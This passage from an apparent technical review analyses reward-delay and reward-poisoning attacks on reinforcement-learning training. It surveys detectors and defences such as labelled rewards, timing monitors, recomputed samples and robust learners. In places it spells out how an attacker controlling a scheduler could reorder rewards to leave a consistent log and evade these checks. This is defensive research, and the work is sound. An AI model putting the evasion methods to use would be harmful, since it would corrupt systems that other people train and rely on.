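Testing only for linear relationships is also a problem for rewards. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 at random, the agent picks 0 or 1 at random, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The state and action together determine the reward, but neither is correlated with it alone. A linear test would miss the link at every lag, whether or not the reward was delayed.

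In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) replaced the partial correlations with a comparison of predictions. The implicit null hypothesis is that earlier observations and actions do not improve a forecast of the next observation. First, a random forest predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict what the forest got wrong. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses those from the two previous steps. Both models learn from the first 70% of the record, and their errors on the remaining 30% give the score:

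score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Negative results count as zero. If history reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.58, the score is 0.42.

Mysore evaluated this score in 960 runs, covering six control tasks, three algorithms, six levels of noise and 10 seeds. The noise again carried over from step to step, more strongly at higher levels. The score rose with the noise level, as intended, in seven of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm. It fell in eight and showed no significant trend in one. The clearest rise was for PPO on HalfCheetah, where the rank correlation between noise level and score was 0.78.

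Mysore attributes the falling scores to the random forest, which in simple tasks can learn the pattern of the noise and leave nothing for the second stage to find. The low scores could also be correct. This kind of noise is itself Markov, because its next value depends only on its current value, so the observations may become nearly Markov too when the noise swamps the real signal.

The score worked much better when part of the state was missing. When Mysore hid the two velocities in CartPole, the score for a trained agent rose from 0.00 to 0.42. Without the velocities, an agent with the standard network earned an average return of only 43, while one that also saw the two previous observations reached the maximum of 500. But for an agent acting at random, hiding the velocities raised the score only to 0.002. A supervisor who applied this score to the earliest part of training might therefore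 see very little, although the contradiction test works best there.

Mysore says the method has no formal guarantee about false alarms or missed violations. The tests did not cover rewards or delays, and image states would first have to be converted into a small set of numbers. A supervisor could adapt the score by using the logged reward as the quantity to predict, which would make the score a version of the lag test. With two previous steps of history, it would directly cover only delays of one or two steps. The linear second stage would also have trouble with the matching example.

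Both scores were designed to diagnose poor observations, not to find attackers. To detect a reward delay, the supervisor needs a test that uses the rewards.

### Late observations are hard to detect too

The closest evidence on how detectable a delay is comes from experiments with delayed observations. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander. They trained a DQN, stopped its learning and fitted the detectors to 30 clean runs. To simulate a delay, they replaced each observation after step 166 in recorded runs with one from up to 10 steps earlier.

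The researchers' main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a faulty step a higher score than a clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so they compared each faulty step with the same step of a matching clean run. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.90 when they compared late steps with early ones, but only 0.54 with matched steps.

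The best detectors reached at least 0.997 for sensor noise, missing readings, shuffled readings and a sudden shift in the observations. The best result for the delay was 0.697, from a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then scores the prediction error. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the delayed steps would also flag 85% of the clean ones.

Its actual alarm threshold was much stricter, so the detector rarely raised an alarm during the delay. It took an average of 323 steps to raise one, out of the 334 that remained after the delay began, with missed delays counted as 334. The fastest detector took 73 steps on average, but its AUROC was only 0.533, so its alarms had little to do with the delay.

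A delayed observation is hard to spot because it shows a state that the spacecraft really was in a moment earlier, so a detector that looks for unusual states will not flag it. Delayed rewards give an attacker the same advantage. But the experiment concerns delayed observations in the records of a trained agent, so its numbers do not measure how hard a reward delay would be to detect during training.

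Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended their comparison to six tasks and 15 detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They report an AUROC of about 0.68 for their new detector on observation delays, both in LunarLander and in a simplified version of Breakout. They excluded the delay from the other four tasks before testing any detector, because a longer delay did not reliably change the data more. This may be because movements such as running repeat, so an observation from one full stride earlier looks almost the same as the current one.

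None of the 15 detectors reads the rewards, so their scores stayed exactly the same when Mittag and colleagues made the rewards drift and changed nothing else. A CUSUM run on the rewards detected the drift, with an AUROC of 0.51 for the mildest drift, rising to 0.96 for the strongest. That result probably would not carry over to a delay, because a pure delay, unlike a drift, barely changes the average reward unless the agent starts to play worse.

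### Delays that leave a consistent log

Even a perfect test of the Markov property would miss some delays. In the two-state problem with a one-step delay, the current state already determines the logged reward, so the delayed reward is itself Markov. The log contains no contradictions, earlier steps add no information, and every test and score in this section would correctly find nothing wrong.

That blind spot is fairly harmless because the agent still learns to choose R. The attacker who chooses rewards after seeing the action can produce a more dangerous log. If it releases a stored 0 after every A and a stored 1 after every B in the one-state problem, the log will look like one from an ordinary problem in which B is the better action.

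The attacker can continue only while its store contains the rewards it needs. Each A adds a 1 to the store and uses up a 0, and each B does the opposite. If the agent chooses uniformly, a store of 100 rewards of each kind lasts about 10,000 steps on average, while a store of four of each lasts about 25. The 8-step limit on the delay would shorten this time further.

The attack becomes harder to sustain as it succeeds. Once the agent prefers B and takes it on 90% of steps, 100 stored 1s last the attacker only about 125 steps. The attacker must then release a 0 after some of the B actions, which creates contradictions. Until then, the supervisor has no reason for suspicion from the log alone, and would need independent knowledge of what A and B should have earned to expose the swap.

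## Can the delay be caught where rewards are produced and delivered?

A supervisor can catch a late reward as soon as it arrives if the reward carries a trustworthy label showing which step earned it. The learner compares the label with the step it is about to record, which requires no statistics and works even when the attacker leaves a perfectly consistent log. However, the label is hard to protect on a computer that the attacker partly controls.

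### Matching rewards to steps

The label can be a timestamp, a sequence number that rises by one with each reward, or a transition identifier such as "episode 12, step 340". How the learner checks the label matters more than its format. Sarkar and colleagues considered a minimal defence in which the learner checks only that each reward is newer than the last. A stricter learner accepts a reward only if its identifier matches the transition it is about to complete.

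The table applies both rules to the earlier six-step example. The attacker has stored two rewards of 0, from steps −1 and 0, and releases the older one first.

| Step the learner is recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reordering: step that earned the reward | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Order check | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Identifier check | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
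| Reward shifting: step that earned the reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Order check | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Identifier check | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The order check catches one of the five misplaced rewards under free reordering. It catches none of the six under reward shifting, because those rewards arrive late but in order. The identifier check catches all eleven and passes only the reward that arrived on time.

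Sequence numbers also reveal missing rewards. In the shifting example, the jump from 3 to 5 shows that the attacker dropped the reward from step 4. But an attacker who delays every reward by the same amount leaves no gap, and a fixed delay was enough to ruin training in Pong and Breakout.

A learner that finds a mismatch can hold the transition until the right reward arrives. The attacker can then slow the training or withhold rewards, but can't credit them to the wrong actions. The learner should report transitions whose rewards never come, because if it silently skipped them, an attacker in a task with random rewards could drop the high rewards for one action and make that action look worse than it is.

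### Where the label must come from

In the earlier example of a lane-keeping car, a compromised scheduler can delay the task that computes the reward from a camera image. If that task adds a timestamp only when it finishes, a reward that is eight steps late gets a fresh timestamp and passes both checks.

The camera should therefore number each image when it captures it. The reward task has to use that image and copy its number into the reward's record. If the task runs late and reads the newest image instead, it will score the wrong moment. The state needs the same number. When the state and the reward come from different sensors, such as a camera and a GPS receiver, the devices need synchronised clocks and the learner has to tolerate small timing differences. At 10 steps per second, a tolerance of just under 50 milliseconds still ties each reward to a single step.

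These labels would work well against the attacker that Sarkar and colleagues describe, which can delay tasks but cannot write to the memory of other processes. But if the labels come from the system clock, an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to falsify them without touching the reward task. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of how far digital clocks can be trusted, concludes that security research has not adequately addressed the risk from privileged software. If the attacker could relabel the six rewards in the example as 1 to 6, both checks would pass every time. A counter inside the camera would be harder to falsify than the system clock.

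Images that travel over a network need further protection. The camera can add a digital signature covering both the image and its number, so that the learner can detect any change to either. The learner holds only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. A secret key shared by the camera and the learner would be risky, because this attacker can read the learner's memory and might steal the key.

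The check should be part of the function that stores a transition, because the compromised scheduler could skip it if it ran as a separate task. Sarkar and colleagues expect that keeping states and rewards synchronised will often require hardware support, but they leave the design of such defences to future work.

### Rewards can be late on a healthy robot

In a typical game simulator, one function call returns the next state and the reward together, so there is no queue for a scheduler to rearrange. Robots are more exposed to this attack. In ROS 2, a framework for robot software, a program's components exchange messages, and each incoming message triggers a function called a callback. The ROS 2 executor decides which callback runs next. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operating system decides when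 the executor's threads run. An attacker could therefore delay a reward through either the executor or the operating system.

ROS 2 is designed to make the executor easy to replace. A custom executor has to define only one function, `spin_once()`, according to the Python reference page *rclpy.executors module*. The ROSCon slides *Executors in ROS 2* describe the executor as "intended to be extended". An unfamiliar executor is therefore not suspicious in itself, although a supervisor could compare the installed executor with a trusted copy.

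Even the default executor can deliver rewards late. In each round, it collects the callbacks that are ready and runs each one to completion once, however many messages are waiting for it. If two reward messages arrive every round and the queue keeps them all, the reward callback falls one message further behind each round, so after eight rounds it is eight rewards behind.

Rewards can also be matched with the wrong states if the two travel as separate streams of messages. According to the official ROS 2 documentation page *Executors*, when callbacks take longer than the interval between messages, the executor takes the streams in rotation instead of following the order of arrival. The rewards would presumably stay in order among themselves, so an overloaded robot could produce much the same log as a reward-shifting attack.

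A failed identifier check therefore proves that a reward is late, but not that anyone delayed it on purpose. The learner should reject the mismatched reward in either case. To decide when to raise an alarm, a supervisor could borrow a rule from the detector in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), which ignores brief faults by waiting for repeated anomalies in a short window, such as three in six control cycles. On average, it detected attacks on sensors in 0.35 seconds and attacks on actuators, the parts that move the robot, in 0.61 seconds.

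### Timing attacks on control systems

Engineers who protect power grids and vehicles have studied delays for longer than reinforcement learning researchers have. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) defines a time-delay attack as one that destabilises a control system by holding back measurements or commands. In its example, an attacker causes major disturbances in a small electricity network by delaying an order to disconnect some of the load. The delay may be constant or vary over time.

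An attacker may be able to disrupt a task without touching it. In *Butterfly Attack* (2019), Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues simulated a processor shared by two tasks. A positioning task has priority and needs 10 milliseconds of every 15. A motor-control task needs 5 milliseconds of every 30 and always finishes 15 milliseconds after its scheduled start, because it waits for the positioning task. The attacker blocks some positioning messages, so the positioning task runs only once every 60 milliseconds. The motor-control task then finishes sometimes 5 milliseconds and sometimes 15 milliseconds after its scheduled start.

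Running early sounds harmless, but the motor needs commands at regular intervals. It is certain to stay stable only if:

L + 1.13 × J ≤ 15.06

Here L is the shortest response time in milliseconds and J is the jitter, the difference between the longest and shortest. Before the attack, the left side is 15 + 0 = 15. During the attack it is 5 + 1.13 × 10 = 16.3, and in the simulation the motor became unstable. No task exceeded its time allowance, so a monitor that checked only for overruns would have missed the attack.

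In *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?* (2023), Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack on a real rover and a real drone and largely failed. The rover kept to its route, though its average control error rose by 6.3%. The drone's software sends its control command before it runs the GPS task in each cycle, so delaying the GPS task had no significant effect. Their simple fix is for engineers to test in advance whether the system stays stable when other tasks run less often than planned.

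The failed reproduction is also a reason for caution about reward delays. Sarkar and colleagues swapped rewards in Atari games and did not take over a real robot's scheduler. Still, a mistimed reward may harm a learner more than a mistimed command harms a controller. A controller takes a new measurement every few milliseconds and can correct the effect of one bad command, while a misplaced reward can stay in the replay buffer for many updates.

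An attacker does not always need to control the scheduler. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes an attack named Chronos in which programs without special privileges disrupt the timing of other tasks and make drones and autonomous vehicles lose control. Such a program might be able to delay a reward task, although it would have less control over when each reward arrived.

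### Detecting a delay from outside the processor

Mahfouzi and colleagues suggest setting limits on delay and jitter when engineers design the system, then monitoring both while it runs, but they did not test this. At 10 steps per second, an 8-step reward delay lasts 800 milliseconds, 80 times the jitter in the motor example, so a monitor could allow plenty of ordinary delay and still catch it.

*S3A* (2012) describes a working timing detector. The control task sends messages to an FPGA, a programmable chip separate from the main processor, and the chip uses them to time each iteration. The task takes 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds (millionths of a second), but the chip allows 4.6 to 5.7 because the messages' travel time varies. The chip detected a timing anomaly in 5.7 microseconds. Plain Simplex, an older safety design in which a simple backup controller takes over from a misbehaving one, took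 10,000.

A compromised scheduler cannot slow the chip's clock, which makes the design attractive for protecting rewards. However, the published numbers are running times for a control task, not signal delays. A scheduler can hold back a reward task before it starts, and the task may then run at normal speed. A detector for reward delays would therefore have to measure the whole interval from when the sensor is read to when the reward is delivered.

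Other detectors look for stale data rather than unusual timing. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses a general forecasting model to predict a system's measurements and treats large errors as signs of an attack. The paper tests this method on a simulated power grid, including against attacks that replay old measurements. The method seems poorly suited to Pong because nearly every reward is 0, so a forecaster would be about as wrong about a point that arrives on time as about one that arrives eight steps late.

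Watermarking may transfer better. In *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), the controller adds a random component to its commands that should appear in genuine measurements but not in replayed ones. A Q-learning agent already adds similar randomness when it explores. If the supervisor records which actions were random, a lag test on those steps can show whether the reward responds immediately or several steps later. Because those actions were chosen purely at random, an incomplete state could not create a false link between the reward and earlier actions.

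### Recomputing a sample of rewards

If the labels are in doubt, the supervisor can recompute some rewards. This requires a trustworthy record of the states and actions, a clean copy of the reward function and a machine outside the attacker's control. No published test of the method on delayed rewards appears to exist, but it would catch delays that statistical tests on the log miss. In the two-state problem, taking L in state R earns 0, while the delayed log shows 1. The first check would expose the attacker who logs a 0 after every A and a 1 after every B.

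If a fraction p of the logged rewards is wrong, the probability that n random checks all miss the problem is:

(1 − p)^n

In the earlier example with a nonzero reward on one step in 50, a delay corrupts up to 4% of the entries, and 74 random checks then have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted entry. Checking only the steps with a nonzero logged reward is much faster. If the delay is shorter than the gap between rewards, each of those steps really earned 0, so one check is enough.

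The supervisor should pick the sample of steps to check after the learner has received the rewards, so that the attacker cannot behave well on only those steps. Some rewards, such as scores that a person gave on the spot, cannot be recomputed. Others depend on details that the stored states leave out.

### How few verified rewards are enough?

Verifying rewards can protect the learner as well as expose the attacker. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies how many trustworthy rewards a learner needs in a bandit problem, which has several actions but no states. An attacker sees each action and its reward, then changes the reward by any amount that keeps it between 0 and 1. The learner can use extra resources to see the true reward instead. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the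 best action.

Without verification, an attacker can make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T while corrupting only about log T rewards. The attacker sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks any action other than the one the attacker chose. Once the learner has settled on that action, the attacker rarely needs to corrupt a reward. Evenly spread spot checks could easily miss such an attack. If 1,000 rewards in a million were wrong, 1,000 random checks would miss them all 37% of the time. Checks early in training, while the learner is still comparing actions, would be more useful.

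The defence of Rangi and colleagues follows the same logic. Their Secure-ETC algorithm verifies every reward until it has identified the best action with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then takes that action for the remaining rounds and ignores the rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. The expected number of verified rewards is at most proportional to:

Σ log T / Δ²

The sum runs over the inferior actions, and Δ is the difference in average reward between each of them and the best one. Increasing T from a thousand to a million doubles this number, but halving every Δ quadruples it. The regret also grows only with log T, as it would without an attack, no matter how many rewards the attacker corrupts. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this regret growth if its number of verifications grows more slowly than log T.

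The guarantee is weaker when the number of verifications is fixed. If the attacker can corrupt rewards without limit, some problems with K actions and N verifications lead to regret of at least a constant times T × √(K/N). This is consistent with the log T result because in the hardest problems the actions are almost equally good and Δ is tiny.

Rangi and colleagues mention delayed rewards as a threat but do not analyse them separately. Their guarantee should still cover a delay in a bandit problem, because delivering an old reward in place of a new one is the same as adding the difference between them to the new one. In the one-state problem, Secure-ETC would receive the true rewards of 1 and 0 and commit to A.

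That guarantee does not cover Q-learning, and Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. A bandit learner can ignore further rewards once it has found one good action, but a Q-learning agent has to find a good action in every state that matters, including states it rarely reaches. An action's value also depends on later rewards, so a single corrupted reward can distort the estimates for many earlier states.

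One cautious adaptation would be to train only on verified transitions, discarding any whose reward might be wrong. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem would still apply to a table of Q-values if the supervisor chose which transitions to verify without looking at their rewards, and kept verifying some transitions for every action in every state. However, with 1% of transitions verified, the agent would need roughly 100 times as many steps to collect the same amount of usable data.

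## Which detectors have been proposed for poisoned rewards, and would they catch a delay?

Most of the methods below would probably miss a delay, because they look for unusual values or assume the attacker tampers with only a few rewards. The most promising detector compares each record with the prediction of a model trained on clean data. Its published test involved tampered states, but a supervisor could adapt it to rewards.

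Some methods are detectors, which raise an alarm when they find signs of tampering. Others are robust learners, which are designed to learn a good policy even when some rewards are false. A robust learner doesn't have to detect the attack, so the supervisor gets no warning if it fails. Detectors for hidden triggers address a different problem, in which a trained agent misbehaves only on special inputs.

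These methods were designed to detect attackers who change recorded values, so this section's judgements about delays are inferences and its worked examples are original calculations.

### How a delay differs from the expected attacks

Delaying rewards changes the values logged at each step, but the changes look very different from those most defences are designed for. The table shows this for the one-state problem, in which action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and for a task with rare rewards.

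| Case | Logged values that the task never produces | Share of logged rewards that are wrong | Largest change to a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step late, agent chooses uniformly | None | 50% | 1 |
| One step late, agent takes A on 90% of steps | None | 18% | 1 |
| Random release from a store of eight, agent chooses uniformly | None | 44% | 1 |
| Fixed delay, reward of 1 on one step in 50 | None | Up to 4% | 1 |

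The changes can be as large as the full range of the rewards, but no larger. This bound is too loose to help a defence designed for small changes.

The errors behind the 4% in the last row fall on the transitions that matter most, so this average over all transitions makes the contamination look lighter than it is. If the reward for every point in Pong arrives eight steps late, the transition in which the agent loses the point is wrongly logged with a reward of 0 every time.

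### Looking for unusual records

General-purpose outlier detectors are an obvious first option. An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that it separates from the rest after only a few splits. The Local Outlier Factor flags records whose surroundings are much sparser than those of their nearest neighbours.

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried both on poisoned data in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital might use it to judge a new treatment rule from old patient records. The attacker in the study knows the data and the estimation method, picks the records that most influence the estimate and shifts each by a limited amount.

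In the test of the detectors, the attacker altered 5% of the records, with changes limited to half the typical distance between two states. An attack of this size caused a 334% error in one estimator's results for a simulated HIV treatment. The attack can also target rewards, but the experiments altered only the states.

The next table shows how often each detector flagged altered and clean records. The attacks targeted two estimators, PDIS and WDR. PDIS reweights the recorded rewards by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, and WDR combines similar weights with learned Q-values.

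| Simulation and estimator | Isolation Forest: altered records flagged | Isolation Forest: clean records flagged | Local Outlier Factor: altered records flagged | Local Outlier Factor: clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, WDR | 100% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| HIV, WDR | 47% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| Gridworld, WDR | 100% | 90% | 1% | 7% |
| Cancer, PDIS | 100% | 31% | 0% | 5% |
| HIV, PDIS | 17% | 17% | 32% | 7% |
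| Gridworld, PDIS | 100% | 50% | 3% | 6% |

The four results of 100% come with many false alarms. With 5% of records altered, only 17% of the Isolation Forest's flags in the first row would be correct, and only about 5.5% in the third row, which is hardly better than picking records at random. The highest proportion of correct flags in the table is 19%, for the Local Outlier Factor in the HIV simulation with PDIS, but there it missed two thirds of the altered records.

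A detector that examined only the reward values would do even worse against a delay. Delivering the same rewards in a different order doesn't change their values, so the detector would flag exactly as many as before.

Adding the state and action to each record helps an outlier detector only if the wrong combinations are rare. In the one-state problem with uniform choice and a one-step delay, the log contains A with 1, A with 0, B with 1 and B with 0 in equal numbers, so no combination is an outlier. The supervisor needs a trustworthy sample more than a better outlier detector, because A with 0 never occurs in a clean log and a detector fitted to one could flag it the first time it appeared.

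### Comparing rewards across environments

A different approach trains the agent in several versions of a task and checks whether the rewards vary too much between them. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes this for an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and adds limited amounts to a limited number of rewards to teach the agent a chosen policy.

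The detector raises an alarm if:

variance of observed rewards across environments / variance of expected clean rewards across environments > h

Here h is a threshold that the supervisor chooses. The method assumes the attacker cannot poison every reward in every environment, so tampering makes rewards differ more between environments.

The detector can also miss attacks that change reward values. Suppose three environments have expected average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.09. If an attacker raises the third average to 1.4, the variance becomes 0.39 and the ratio of observed to expected variance is 4.3, which might well set off the alarm. If the attacker lowers the third average to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.33. Adding the same amount to all three averages leaves the ratio at 1.

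Nobody knows how often it would succeed in practice. The paper's introduction refers to experimental results, but the paper reports none and leaves experiments to future work. It also suggests no value for h.

A delay that discards no rewards barely changes the average reward in any environment while the agent behaves as before. Once the agent starts to play worse, the ratio can change, but whether it rises or falls depends on how many environments the attacker reaches. Suppose three versions of Pong have expected scores of 16, 17 and 18. If a delay in the third version lowers its score to −21, the ratio rises from 1 to 469. If delays lower the scores in all three versions to −21, the ratio falls to 0 and the detector does not flag the attack.

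If all the environments run on the same machine, the detector is more likely to stay silent than to raise an alarm, since a compromised scheduler could delay the rewards from each of them. If it did raise an alarm, that would add little information, because the learning curve for the third version would already show the failure, and an ordinary fault in that version would give the same reading.

Bouhaddi and Adi also use the environments to make the agent more robust. The agent averages its Q-values across them and takes the action with the highest average. In the one-state problem, a one-step delay in one of three equally weighted environments would reduce the average action gap from 1 to 0.67, and the agent would still choose A. A delay in all three would reduce the gap to 0.

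### Comparing each record with a trusted model

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested several defences that rely on a clean reference. The attack targets a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action so that an agent can plan ahead. The attacker alters the data that a developer uses to update this model. In the main experiments, it can replace the recorded next state in up to 10% of 5,000 transitions, but it does not change the rewards.

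The attack, SWAAP, first searches for a world model that leads to bad plans while staying close to the real dynamics. It then chooses false next states that push the victim's training towards that model. A setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the attack keeps the size of each change close to that of the world model's ordinary prediction errors. In the main experiments, α was at least 0.9. The attack reduced the average return from 637 to 478 on a task where a simulated dog runs, and from 868 to 775 on one where a simulated humanoid walks.

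The simplest defence follows De-Pois, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021. De-Pois trains a "mimic model" on clean data and flags records that don't match it. Hu and colleagues used the world model from before the update as their reference and measured how far each recorded next state was from that model's prediction. The average relative difference rose only from 0.051 to 0.052 for the running dog and stayed at 0.090 for the walking humanoid, so a supervisor would see almost no sign of the attack.

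They also added up the differences along each trajectory with CUSUM, the running total described earlier for an agent's scores. They chose the alarm threshold from clean trajectories, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Here, AUROC is calculated over whole trajectories rather than single steps.

| Task | α | AUROC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
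| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The detector had some success against the less cautious attack, but at α = 0.9 its performance was close to chance. The figures for the humanoid are rough because they come from only 10 clean and 10 poisoned trajectories.

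Another defence, TRIM, discards the transitions that differ most from the reference and trains on the rest. When TRIM discarded 20% of transitions, the attack on the walking humanoid did more damage than without it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records led TRIM to discard clean ones.

Monitoring the updated world model while the agent was using it revealed more. In the pushing task, the model's average relative error rose from 0.080 to 0.171, but by then the agent was already acting on the poisoned model.

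### Why a reference model should work better against a delay

These results are discouraging, but a reward-delay attacker has much less freedom than SWAAP, which can keep the error in each false record small. The delay attacker has to release a reward it already holds, and that reward may be far from the correct one.

The supervisor would look for delays by training the reference model to predict rewards instead of next states. In Pong, a good model would predict −1 when the ball passes the agent's paddle and 0 for the steps after that. If the −1 arrives eight steps late, the model makes two errors of size 1, one when the −1 is missing and another when it appears. It would make about 40 such errors in a 21–0 loss with delayed rewards, and very few on a clean log.

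Random rewards make the errors less obvious. In the noisy version of the one-state problem, the reference model can at best predict the average rewards, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the agent chooses A and B with equal probability, a one-step delay raises the average size of the model's errors only from 0.48 to 0.50. Even so, the supervisor would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level after about 190 steps, roughly as many as with the lag test.

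Unlike the lag test, the reference model can also expose delays that leave a consistent log, such as the one-step delay in the two-state problem. Recomputing the rewards exposes these delays with more certainty, so a reference model is most useful when the supervisor cannot recompute them, for example because people scored the agent's actions as they happened.

The clean data must come from a time or a machine that the attacker did not control. If the supervisor trained the reference model on the attacked log, the model would learn the delay as normal. In the one-state problem with uniform choice, it would predict a reward of 0.5 for both actions, which is each action's average in the delayed log. If the agent is learning a new task, there may be no earlier clean data.

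A delay is also harder to detect when rewards change slowly. If a robot's reward is its running speed, the reward from the previous step is nearly the same as the current one, so the prediction errors stay small. A short delay would probably also do less harm in such a task.

Finding the wrong rewards does not alone repair the training. In the one-state problem with uniform choice, half of the delayed rewards are wrong. If the supervisor applied TRIM with an accurate reference model and discarded the worst 20% of transitions, this would remove some of the wrong rewards and raise the action gap from 0 to 0.25, enough for the agent to prefer A.

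In a task with rare rewards, however, every nonzero reward arrives on the wrong step, so TRIM would discard them all and the agent would learn from a log of only zero rewards. Holding the transitions and matching the late rewards to them would be better, if the rewards carry trustworthy labels.

### Working back from the smallest possible change

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who alters a table of rewards so that a chosen target policy outperforms every other policy by at least a set margin. The attacker makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by Euclidean distance. The learner sees only the altered table and plans from it.

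An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops as soon as the target policy leads by the required margin, so some competing policies trail it by exactly that margin. The defence uses these policies to work out which true reward tables the attacker could have started from, then picks the policy whose worst result across those tables is best.

In the one-state problem, suppose the attacker wants B to look better than A by 0.1. The smallest change lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.45 and raises B's from 0 to 0.55. A learner without a defence would always choose B and earn a true reward of 0.

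A learner that knows the margin can infer that the true rewards are 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is unknown but not negative. If it takes A with probability p, it earns:

0.45p + 0.55(1 − p) + x(2p − 1)

If p is below 0.5, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. If p is 0.5, the learner earns 0.5 whatever x is. A higher p would lower the guaranteed amount, so the defence takes each action half the time, which does earn 0.5 here.

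Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence policy scores no lower under the true rewards than under the altered ones, provided the assumed margin is at least as large as the real one. In an example with four states, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The figure's caption seems to swap the target policy's scores under the true and altered rewards.) In a navigation task with 9 states and a grid world with 18, the defence policy scored significantly better than the target policy whenever the assumed margin was large enough.

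Choosing that margin is difficult. The defence returns the attacker's target policy if the margin is too small, and may give up the best policy if the margin is too large and nobody has tampered with the rewards. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence by hiding the exact ties, although a wider tolerance for near-ties helps. In the 2023 journal version, which has the same title, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic consider other ways for an attacker to measure the cost of its changes. They find that the guarantees depend heavily on the form of this cost and on what the learner knows about it.

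A reward-delay attacker does not try to make the smallest change to the rewards. Under a fixed one-step delay in the one-state problem, both actions may appear to earn 0.9, so neither policy appears better than the other and there is no margin from which to work backward.

The more capable attacker, who chooses which stored reward to release after seeing the action, could make A appear to earn 0.89 and B appear to earn 1. With a large enough assumed margin, the defence would again take each action half the time. Its guaranteed score would be at least 0.94, but it would earn only 0.5, because the true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B are not among the possibilities covered by the guarantee. It would still do better than always choosing B, which earns 0.

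### When only a small share of rewards is false

Other robust learners allow changes of any size but assume that most rewards are genuine. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, show that ordinary Q-learning can fail badly even then. A version of their example has one action that earns 1 and another that earns −1. The attacker replaces 1% of the first action's rewards with −199 and 1% of the second's with 199. The first action's average becomes:

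0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−199) = −1

The second action's average becomes 1 by the same arithmetic, so Q-learning reverses its ranking of the actions. More extreme false rewards would push the Q-values further from their true values, without limit.

Their defence keeps all past rewards for each state and action and estimates the average with a trimmed mean. It splits the rewards into two halves and uses the first to set a lower and an upper limit. It then moves any value in the second half that lies outside the limits to the nearer limit, and averages the results. The share of rewards beyond each limit is:

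share = 8ε + 24 × ln(4/δ) / M

ε is the largest fraction of rewards the attacker may corrupt, δ is the accepted probability of failure and M is the number of rewards. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and M = 10,000, the share is about 9% at each end. In the example, nearly all of the first action's rewards are 1, so both limits are 1 and the defence replaces every −199 with 1.

Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any Q-value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations, until it reaches a floor proportional to √ε. The learner must know ε, and the theorem for the trimmed mean requires it to be below 1/16, or 6.25%. The analysis also assumes a simulator that supplies an independent sample for every state and action in every iteration, whereas an agent that learns by playing a game gets only one sample per step. Maity and Mitra mention research on communication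 delays, but distinguish those "structured" disturbances from the arbitrary ones they study.

Trimming would not restore the action gap in the one-state problem. With a fixed one-step delay and an agent that takes A on 90% of steps, 90% of the rewards logged for each action are ones and 10% are zeros. Limits at 9% leave both averages at about 0.9, and limits at 15% raise both to 1. Any method that ignores the order of each action's rewards has the same problem here, because a fixed delay gives both actions the same reward distribution.

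The theorem holds only if the corruption is limited for each state and action separately, so it may not apply even when rewards are rare and a delay corrupts at most 4% of the log, as in the earlier example. In the Pong example, all the rewards for the transition that loses the point are false. Trimming may also remove genuine rewards. If an action wins 5% of the time and the defence trims 9% at each end, its estimated reward falls to 0 even without an attack.

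### Training a learner against attackers

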